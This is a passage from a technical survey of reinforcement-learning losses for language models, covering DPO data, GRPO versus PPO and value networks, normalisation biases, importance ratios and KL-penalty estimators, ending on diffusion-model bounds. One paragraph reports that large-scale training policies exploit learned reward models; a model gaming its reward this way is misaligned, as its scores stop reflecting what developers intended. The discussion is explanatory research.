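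Training on fresh pairs of the model's own responses did not help with programming. On introductory APPS problems, iterative DPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. Test cases supplied the labels, so noisy judgements did not cause the drop. But when the model failed to write a correct program, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so in many pairs for hard problems the model had written only the rejected response. This may have contributed to the failure, although Tang and colleagues got good results when only one response in each pair came from the starting model.

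Pairs freshly sampled from the model being trained can also do harm, since the refusals in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment came from the model they were training. Two samples from the same model are often nearly alike, and displacement is worst when the responses in a pair are similar. Choosing the best and worst of 25 responses, as Swamy and colleagues did, gives a clearer contrast but requires far more sampling and a separate reward model.

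Cleaning a fixed dataset is a less expensive option. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, examined five public DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback and the one used to train Tülu 3. In four of them, only 70% to 80% of the preference labels matched an independent reward model's scores. Some of the mismatches are surely the reward model's mistakes, but removing weak prompts and doubtful pairs produced a mixture that was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset, the best of the five, and gave better results on key benchmarks.

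## GRPO and the removal of the value network, 2024 to 2025

Online training usually beat DPO in the comparisons of 2024, but PPO, the standard online method, needed four networks. Two papers from February 2024 proposed removing one of them, the value network. Within a year, DeepSeek had trained a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model without one, and most open-source developers then did the same.

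### What a value network does

PPO's value network predicts the final reward from a partly written response. Suppose a model is solving a mathematics problem where a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the network predicts 0.6. The model then makes an algebra mistake, the prediction falls to 0.05, and the final answer is wrong. The drop shows where the mistake happened, even though the reward is given only at the end.

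PPO converts these predictions into advantages using generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which has a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in the prediction caused by that token, so the slip gets −0.55 and its neighbours get about zero. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction just before the token, so every token up to and including the slip gets −0.6 and every token after it gets −0.05. Lowering λ makes the advantages depend more on predictions and less on the actual outcome, which is called bootstrapping. This reduces noise, but errors in the predictions bias the policy's updates.

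Besides taking up memory and compute, a value network is hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that normally only the last token receives a reward, while the network has to be accurate at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the network is even harder to train for reasoning models, because they often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final answer.

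### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

The simplest alternative is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It samples a response y and changes the parameters in the direction r · ∇log π(y|x), which makes the response more likely in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward has no effect on the average update:

E[ b · ∇log π(y|x) ] = b · Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = b · ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0

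The sum is zero because π · ∇log π equals ∇π and probabilities always add up to 1. But b can move outside the sum only if it is the same for every response the policy could sample. It can still depend on the prompt or, when the update concerns a single token, on the text before that token.

A good baseline can remove much of the noise in policy gradient updates. Suppose a policy with one adjustable parameter picks A or B with equal probability, and ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A earns a reward of 10 and B earns 9, sampling A gives an update of 5 and sampling B gives −4.5. The average update is 0.25, but estimating it accurately takes many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 from each reward makes both updates exactly 0.25.

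*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) computes its baseline from extra samples instead of a value network. It uses REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a 2019 method that draws k responses to each prompt and subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other k − 1. Because the responses are sampled independently, the baseline does not depend on the response being scored, so subtracting it does not bias the gradient estimate.

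They also argued that the noise PPO was designed to control is a smaller problem for language models, because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, whereas a robot policy starts out random. In their PPO runs, reward rose steadily as λ increased and was highest at λ = 1, which uses no bootstrapping. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm.

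The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's responses over reference responses. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and REINFORCE used a running average of past rewards as its baseline.

| Method | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
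| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The PPO results look suspiciously poor. On the dialogue task with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's averaged 60.6, so this PPO run may have gone wrong. The table is therefore better evidence that RLOO works than that PPO cannot work.

### GRPO's group average

Junxiao Song of the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO samples a group of G responses to one prompt and gives response i the advantage

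A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose two of eight responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the others about −0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

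The group mean includes the response's own reward, which violates the condition in the proof. This is harmless because r_i minus the group mean is always (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage, so with eight responses the updates shrink by an eighth. The proof does not cover dividing by the standard deviation, and researchers later found that this step introduces a bias.

The full objective, which training maximises, applies PPO's clipping to every token:

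(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_it · A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · k_it ]

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρ_it is PPO's probability ratio for token t of that response. The last term, k_it, estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy. PPO instead subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token. Guo and colleagues say this may discourage long responses.

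A_i has no index t because every token in a response gets the same advantage. In the algebra example, GRPO would discourage the correct steps before the slip as strongly as the slip itself. It relies on correct steps appearing more often in successful responses than in failed ones, so that these misplaced penalties average out over many samples.

DeepSeek first tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate mathematical solutions. Training used about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the model's majority vote over several attempts, but not the chance that at least one attempt was right. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training seemed to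 make the model produce correct answers more reliably without adding fundamental ability. In a separate test of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better when a reward model scored each step of the solution, which suggests that giving every token the same credit hurt performance even on short responses.

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that GRPO worked at a far larger scale. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without an imitation stage, starting from a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Fixed rules set the reward by checking whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The maximum response length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later.

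R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. Its average response length grew steadily as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, therefore also went through two rounds of imitation and a second round of reinforcement learning, and scored 79.8% on AIME.

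DeepSeek kept PPO's KL penalty and clipping but weakened both so much that they had little effect. It set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not limit how far the policy could drift over the whole run. The closed-form policy therefore no longer describes what such a run moves toward. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, the clipping range ε was 10, compared with PPO's usual 0.2, so a token had to become more than 11 times as likely before clipping took effect.

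### How much the algorithm contributed

GRPO alone can't explain R1-Zero's results, because DeepSeek had used it a year earlier for a gain of about five points on each of two easier benchmarks. Between that work and R1-Zero, the reward, the base model and the length of training all changed.

The earlier model learned from a trained reward model, while R1-Zero's rewards came from rules. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. They did use reward models to make R1 more helpful and harmless, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, for the same reason. Removing the value network does not address RLHF's vulnerability to this exploitation.

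The base model also mattered. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models failed to improve AIME scores, as longer responses became repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% on AIME after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek's large base model was pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models.

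Guo and colleagues also compared GRPO with PPO on MATH problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close with λ at 1. They preferred GRPO because it needed less tuning, memory and compute. On this evidence, GRPO mainly made a very large run practical, while the verifiable rewards and the base model probably account for most of the gain in ability.

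### The case for value networks

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance thought developers had given up on value networks too early. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO. The model's responses soon became much shorter, and it scored only 5.6% on AIME. They found two causes of this collapse.

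One problem was the common practice of starting the value network as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it gives low scores to unfinished ones. A value network copied from it therefore predicts too little reward early in a response, which makes early tokens look better than expected. The policy learns to favour those tokens, and its responses get shorter.

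The other was λ. At λ = 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, and a token 1,000 places earlier with a weight of around 10^−23, so in a long response the value network was learning almost entirely from its own predictions.

Their repair, VC-PPO, first trains the value network on responses from a frozen policy, then uses λ = 1 for the value network's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. The two were nearly equal on science questions and competitive programming. In shorter runs, setting λ to 1 for the policy as well cut the AIME score from 41.9% to 29.4%. This conflicts with Ahmadian and colleagues' earlier finding that bootstrapping only hurts, though their responses were far shorter and their value network was not pretrained in this way.

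*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) went further by making λ depend on response length l. It set λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 · l), which is 0.9 for 200 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. With this and several other changes, the same Qwen model reached 60% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's GRPO run on that model had scored 47%, and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, had scored 50%.

It is less clear how much of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO came from the value network. VAPO also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, and without this it scored 54%. With a fixed λ it scored 45%, below DAPO, and without first preparing the value network it scored 11%. VAPO also kept GRPO's practice of sampling 16 responses to each prompt, which added five points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so ten points is three problems. The experiments show that a value network can work on long reasoning and may raise the best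 achievable score, but a small mistake in setting it up can make results worse than having no value network.

Critics of GRPO still have to explain why it works on responses of tens of thousands of tokens, since classical theory predicts that it should fail to identify which tokens deserve credit. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) proposes that the policy network does part of the value network's job. As training computes the parameter updates, information about the outcome flows back through the attention connections to earlier tokens, much as a value network's signal would. The derivation treats text as continuous, so it holds only approximately for real tokens, which are discrete. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that developers dropped value networks because accurate ones were too hard to train, so GRPO's popularity doesn't show that an accurate one would be useless.

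### Long agent tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps, such as running commands or searching the web, before it receives a single reward. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes the case for a value network. They used the same policy objective for PPO and GRPO and varied the batch size (the number of responses or task attempts used for each update).

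A larger batch averages away noise but not bias, so it should help GRPO more. They summarise each method by two numbers. Alignment, c, is how closely its average update points in the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect. The noise scale, ν, is roughly the batch size at which signal and noise are equal. The expected alignment of an update from a batch of size B is then about

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. With 64 attempts per batch, updates score 0.50 under PPO and 0.23 under GRPO. With 4,096 attempts, they score 0.79 under PPO and 0.85 under GRPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 2,100 attempts per batch.

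Longer tasks tend to move this point further out. Each action adds a term to the update, but the whole attempt still gets only one reward. In a simulated running task, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as the number of actions grew from 5 to 200.

Wei and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to complete tasks in a computer terminal over as many as 64 turns. PPO outscored GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512. PPO with a batch of 128 also matched GRPO with a batch of 512 using about a quarter of the compute, 91 GPU-hours against 342. At a batch size of 2,048, the two methods tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. On single-turn mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO caught up with similar versions of PPO at smaller batch sizes, 256 or 1,024.

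R1-Zero used batches of 512, a size at which PPO still led on the terminal tasks. But the terminal-task results come from one small model, with one training run per setting. PPO's value network also had access to the hidden tests that determined the reward, an advantage it wouldn't have on many real tasks.

Ordinary value networks may also struggle on such tasks. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that as tasks get longer, a standard PPO value network becomes little better than chance at telling which actions helped. *FOCUS* (2026) tries to correct this by restarting the agent from the points where the value network has most to learn and observing what happens. With a 9-billion-parameter model and the same generation budget for each method, it scored 55.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web research. The best of the other methods, which included GRPO, scored 7.2 points lower.

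Other researchers accept that GRPO spreads credit too evenly but want to fix this without a value network. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that value networks tend to be badly biased when rewards are rare and that GRPO doesn't distinguish between steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, using the model's uncertainty at that step to set the proportions. It had the highest average success rates among the methods compared on simulated household and shopping tasks, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. *GAGPO* (2026) keeps GRPO's groups but passes credit back from step to step with a formula like GAE, which restores PPO's bootstrapping without a value network.

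## Errors found in the simplified losses and their repair, 2025 to 2026

After DeepSeek-R1, many groups trained reasoning models with GRPO, often by copying the published formula or existing open-source code. During 2025, researchers found that the gradient of the GRPO loss differs from the intended one in how it normalises rewards, corrects for out-of-date samples and applies the KL penalty. These differences are all small when responses are short and the policy stays near its starting point, which helps explain why few people had noticed them.

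### Dividing by length and by reward spread

GRPO divides each response's total token loss by the response's length before averaging over the group, and it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that both divisions bias training.

The ordinary policy gradient weights every token in a response by the full advantage, whereas GRPO first divides the advantage by the response's length. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000. GRPO gives each token in the short answer a weight of −0.01 and each token in the long one −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less, and on problems the model usually fails, its wrong answers grow longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

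Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt matters. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. With pass-or-fail rewards, the ordinary gradient raises p itself. The standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇( 2 · arcsin √p )

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that dividing by the standard deviation of rewards is part of the objective, not just a rescaling. Under this objective, raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

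The effect is weaker in groups of realistic size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) expresses the update in terms of each group's actual standard deviation, which is zero when all the answers are wrong. For a prompt with a 1% pass rate, this happens in 85% of groups of 16 responses. Averaged over all groups, that prompt gets about twice the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, compared with five times in very large groups.

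It's debatable whether this second bias is a mistake. Extra weight on hard prompts may be useful, and statisticians use the same arcsine formula to even out the noise in measured proportions. But GRPO gives just as much extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves, which is harder to justify.

The length bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every training text has the same length and the division only rescales the loss. The division was also harmless in the 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, where every continuation was exactly 24 tokens long.

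Longer responses can be a symptom of the error in GRPO's loss, but when R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, many people took the growth as a sign of deeper reasoning. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a repaired version that divides by a constant and leaves out the standard deviation. Responses lengthened under both losses as reward increased. Under GRPO, they kept lengthening after the reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this extra growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter, with similar accuracy.

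The loss therefore caused some of the lengthening in these runs, while some accompanied real improvement. We can't infer the proportions for R1-Zero, which was over 400 times larger, from this experiment. Later losses often use a different repair, dividing by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token in it counts equally.

### Token ratios in place of a sequence ratio

To use their hardware efficiently, developers sample a large batch of responses and make several updates from it. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Importance sampling corrects for this exactly by multiplying each response's contribution by π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), where π_old is the policy that generated the response. This ratio is the product of the per-token ratios ρ_t. PPO and GRPO instead multiply each token's contribution by its own ρ_t, which corrects for the choice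 of that token but not for the text before and after it. DeepSeek has also published GRPO with the whole-response ratio, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows when the per-token version is good enough. If each ratio is written as 1 + δ_t, the exact ratio is

∏ (1 + δ_t) = 1 + Σ δ_t + terms that multiply two or more δs together

The per-token loss leaves out the last group of terms. If every δ is 0.001, the approximation is almost exact for 24 tokens, but for 10,000 tokens it gives 11 when the exact ratio is about 22,000. Real δs partly cancel, so the error is normally far smaller, but it still grows with length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the gradient of the per-token surrogate matches the true one where the current and sampling policies are the same. They are the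 same only for the first update from each batch.

The approximation is less reliable in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A small change in parameters can change which experts the router chooses and abruptly alter a token's probability. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team found that about 10% of the experts used for a given response changed after every update in a 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers.

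GRPO did not converge properly on this model unless the team stored the old policy's expert choices and reused them when computing the ratios. This fix, Routing Replay, requires extra memory and communication between machines. Zheng and colleagues also report that GRPO runs on very large models can collapse, often irreversibly. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and carefully retuning the settings did not fix the collapsed runs.

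Their replacement, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

s = ( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )^(1/|y|)

GSPO's ratio, s, is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so fluctuations in individual tokens largely average out. GSPO also clips whole responses, with limits of 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the GRPO baseline. Suppose one token in a correct 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the others stay the same. GRPO drops only that token from the update. GSPO drops the whole response, because s is 1.0007, which exceeds the upper limit. In a 10,000-token response, s would be only 1.00007, so GSPO would keep the response.

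GSPO discarded roughly 100 times as many tokens as GRPO but reached higher training accuracy and benchmark scores with the same compute. It also did not need Routing Replay. Alibaba then used it to train its latest Qwen3 models.

These results are stronger than the theory behind them. Zheng and colleagues argue that a correction should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the whole response. But because of the exponent 1/|y|, s is not the exact correction either. In the 10,000-token example, s is 1.001, while the exact correction is 22,000. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model of the same size with and without s as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit seems to come from which responses it drops. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026)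 points out that using one ratio per response blurs differences between tokens and that the tight limits may slow learning.

### Keeping the rare tokens

The Chinese company MiniMax had a different problem with clipping while training a 456-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), GRPO failed to encourage long reasoning in early experiments because of how it treated words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck". These words often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, but the base model rarely used them.

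Clipping affects rare tokens most because it depends on the relative change in a token's probability. A token whose probability rises from 1% to 2% has a ratio of 2, above the usual limit of 1.2, while one that rises from 90% to 99% has a ratio of 1.1. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates from each batch, so a rare but useful token could contribute to the first round and be excluded from the rest.

MiniMax's loss, CISPO, limits the weight of such a token instead of dropping it. For each token, training maximises

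min(ρ_t, 1 + ε) · A · log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

and treats the first factor as a constant when computing the gradient. A token whose ratio is too high still contributes, but with a capped weight. The cap makes the gradient slightly biased, as *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges. Lambert describes this as accepting some bias in return for less variance.

In a test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps. MiniMax still used CISPO a year later for *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a study by Khatri and others that found CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms.

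GSPO discards far more tokens than GRPO, and CISPO discards none, yet both beat GRPO in their developers' tests. Both results can hold if GRPO's problem is which tokens it drops rather than how many. In a mixture-of-experts model, a single token's ratio may mostly reflect a change of expert, and in any model a high ratio may mean only that the token was rare. Neither company's paper compares its loss with the other's.

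*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps GRPO but skips responses with a negative advantage during training if the current policy has moved too far from the one that sampled them. DeepSeek reports that this stabilised some otherwise unstable runs.

### Three estimators of the KL penalty

The error in the KL penalty comes from using a good estimate of a quantity as if its gradient were also a good estimate. In 2020, John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, wrote a blog post comparing three ways to estimate the KL divergence from samples. For a response y drawn from the policy, let u = π_ref(y)/π(y). The estimators are

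k1 = −log u

k2 = (log u)² / 2

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The average of k1 over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition. The average of u is Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. The extra u − 1 in k3 therefore averages to zero, so k3 is also correct on average. k3 usually varies less from sample to sample than k1, and it is never negative.

In the earlier case of two responses, the reference policy picks A and B equally often and the trained policy picks A 90% of the time. The estimator k1 is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, while k3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Both average to the true value of 0.37. The estimator k2 averages 0.28, so it is biased.

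InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracted k1 from the reward. GRPO put k3 in the loss instead, and many open-source projects did the same.

### The gradient of each estimator

A change in the policy affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It alters the value of k for each response, and it alters how often each response occurs:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y)]

When software differentiates a loss computed on a fixed set of samples, it produces only the first term. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out that term for each estimator:

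- For k1, it is E[∇log π], which is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline has no effect on the average update. The penalty adds noise and nothing else.
- For k2, it is E[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π], which is the correct gradient of the reverse KL. The only biased estimator of the three is the one with the right gradient.
- For k3, it is E[(1 − u) · ∇log π]. The part with the 1 averages to zero, and since π · u = π_ref, the rest equals −Σ π_ref · ∇log π. This is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward KL. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse".)

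All of k3's restraining effect therefore comes from u − 1, a term that Schulman included only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the estimate correct on average but double the strength of the penalty.

For the two-response case, let z be the logit of A, so that the policy picks A with probability p = σ(z). The correct gradient with respect to z is p(1 − p) · log(p/(1 − p)), and k3's is p − 0.5:

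| Probability of A | KL divergence | Gradient from k1 | Correct gradient (k2) | Gradient from k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The k3 gradient matches the correct one near the reference policy, so a short run or a strongly penalised one would not reveal the error. When the policy picks A with probability 0.99, the k3 gradient is about 11 times too large on average. Almost all of that average comes from the rare samples of B, which contribute 48.5 each, compared with 0.005 for each sample of A. A batch of 16 samples contains no B 85% of the time, so the penalty is usually close to zero and occasionally very large.

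The error also changes the target policy of training. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is β · π_ref/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1, k3's target policy gives them probabilities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57, fairly close to the closed-form policy's 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. At β = 0.1, the closed-form policy gives A a probability of about 5 in a billion, while k3's target still gives it 2.5%. The closed-form policy therefore doesn't correctly describe what GRPO with this penalty would converge to.

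Even k2 gives only part of the gradient if the software applies it to each token separately. An early token affects the text that follows, and so how much KL divergence later tokens add, but a separate loss for each token ignores this effect. Yao and colleagues restore the missing part by summing log(π/π_ref) over each token and all later ones, multiplying the sum by β, and subtracting the result from that token's advantage.

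### Experiments with the KL estimators

Tang and Munos first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics problems. With β = 0.001, k3 and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at each KL distance, presumably because the policy stayed close to the reference.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter one, using the smaller model's own samples. The two models' probabilities started far apart. The correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while k3 reduced it only slightly. Including each token's effect on later tokens in the gradient reduced the divergence even faster.

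Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both positions, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Estimator and position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

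Training with k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, was stable because k3 still pulls the policy towards the reference at every token. But k1 in the reward produced better models. With Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were not part of training. With Llama, they were 16% and 4%.

These comparisons used the same β for both methods. Lower values of β gave better scores in these experiments, and k3 can constrain the policy more strongly than the correct gradient at the same β, so part of k3's deficit may come from an overly strong penalty. Shah and colleagues also trained on responses from outdated policies, a common way to save time in large runs. Both stable configurations prevented instability that appeared without a KL penalty, so the penalty may still be useful when an automatic checker supplies the reward.

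Shah and colleagues' advice to put k1 in the reward conflicts with the analysis by Yao and colleagues, who found that doing so distorts GRPO's objective. The disagreement seems to come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Including the penalty in the reward changes that standard deviation, which changes the weight of the whole prompt. Shah and colleagues used leave-one-out advantages or Dr. GRPO, neither of which divides by it. A developer who removes the division can put the penalty in the reward without this side effect.

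### Corrections and continued use

*DeepSeek-V3.2* repairs k3 by multiplying it by ρ, the ratio between the current policy and the one that sampled the response. This corrects the estimate for outdated samples. If the software differentiates ρ as well as k3, it also restores the missing part of each token's gradient. In the two-response case at p = 0.9, that part is −0.20, which reduces k3's gradient from 0.40 to the correct 0.20.

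Others have switched to k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the penalty to whole responses, where k3's u can become extremely large. If a response's log-probability is 20 nats lower under the policy than under the reference, k3 is about 485 million and k2 is 200. In a test on Sudoku, k2 was the most reliable of the three estimators. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers k2 as a penalty on reverse KL and k3 as a deliberate penalty on forward KL.

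The uncorrected version was still common in mid-2026. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book dated July, concludes that nearly every GRPO implementation gets this penalty wrong. This is one engineer's judgement, not a count, but papers from the same year support it. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that k2 has the correct gradient but uses k3 for its main results. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the k3 penalty in its loss but sets β to zero, so the error has no effect.

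Repairs can introduce new errors. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. With one setting, the code corrected the KL term using an average ratio for the whole response when it should have used each token's own ratio. The training loss fell normally, and no measurement during training revealed the problem.

### Why models trained with flawed losses did well

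The KL error often did little damage because the penalty was very weak, as in DeepSeek-R1, or absent, as in DAPO and CISPO. Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning models can be trained without the penalty because a rule that checks answers, unlike a reward model, stays reliable as the policy moves away from the reference.

GRPO's two divisions also mostly preserve the direction of learning. They multiply each response's contribution by a positive number, so training still encourages correct answers and discourages wrong ones. A policy that always answers correctly maximises both the pass rate p and 2 · arcsin √p. The divisions matter when the model can't solve every prompt, because they affect which prompts it improves on and how many tokens it uses in wrong answers.

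Large gains from other sources also made flaws in the loss harder to see. Liu and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model averaged 33% on five benchmarks when given only the question, but 8% when the question was placed in R1-Zero's prompt template. With suitable training questions, reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% from either starting point. Most of the apparent gain with the template therefore came from recovering ability the model already had, and even a fairly poor loss might recover much of it.

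The token ratios caused more serious problems, since they could prevent a large mixture-of-experts model from training at all. The KL error becomes serious when one model learns to imitate a very different model, because the KL divergence is then the whole objective and no separate reward guides training.

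## Variational bounds in diffusion models, 2020 to 2026

Every loss described so far uses the probability of a response, which an ordinary language model can calculate exactly. Diffusion models can't calculate this probability exactly, so researchers either train them with bounds on it or avoid using it.

Training a diffusion model starts with adding noise to real images in many small steps until nothing recognisable is left. A neural network learns to undo each step. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Countless sequences of noisier images can lead to the same final image, and nobody can compute that image's probability, which is the total probability of all those sequences.

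### From the bound to the simplified loss

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, turned the standard bound on this probability into a very simple loss. Let x_0 be a real image and x_1 to x_T its noisier versions. The noising process q is fixed, and p is the model. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

log p(x_0) = log E_q[ p(x_0, …, x_T) / q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0) ] ≥ E_q[ log( p(x_0, …, x_T) / q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0) ) ]

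The right-hand side is the ELBO. Apart from terms at the two ends, it splits into one KL divergence per step, which compares the model's denoising step with the ideal step given the original image. Both steps are Gaussian with fixed variances, so each KL divergence depends only on the squared distance between their means.

A noisy image is a known mixture of the original and the noise, x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε, so a network that can predict the noise ε can also find the mean. Each step's contribution to the loss is then

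w_t · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where w_t = b_t² / ( 2σ_t² (1 − b_t)(1 − a_t) )

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, b_t is the variance of the noise added at step t, and σ_t² is the variance of the model's denoising step.

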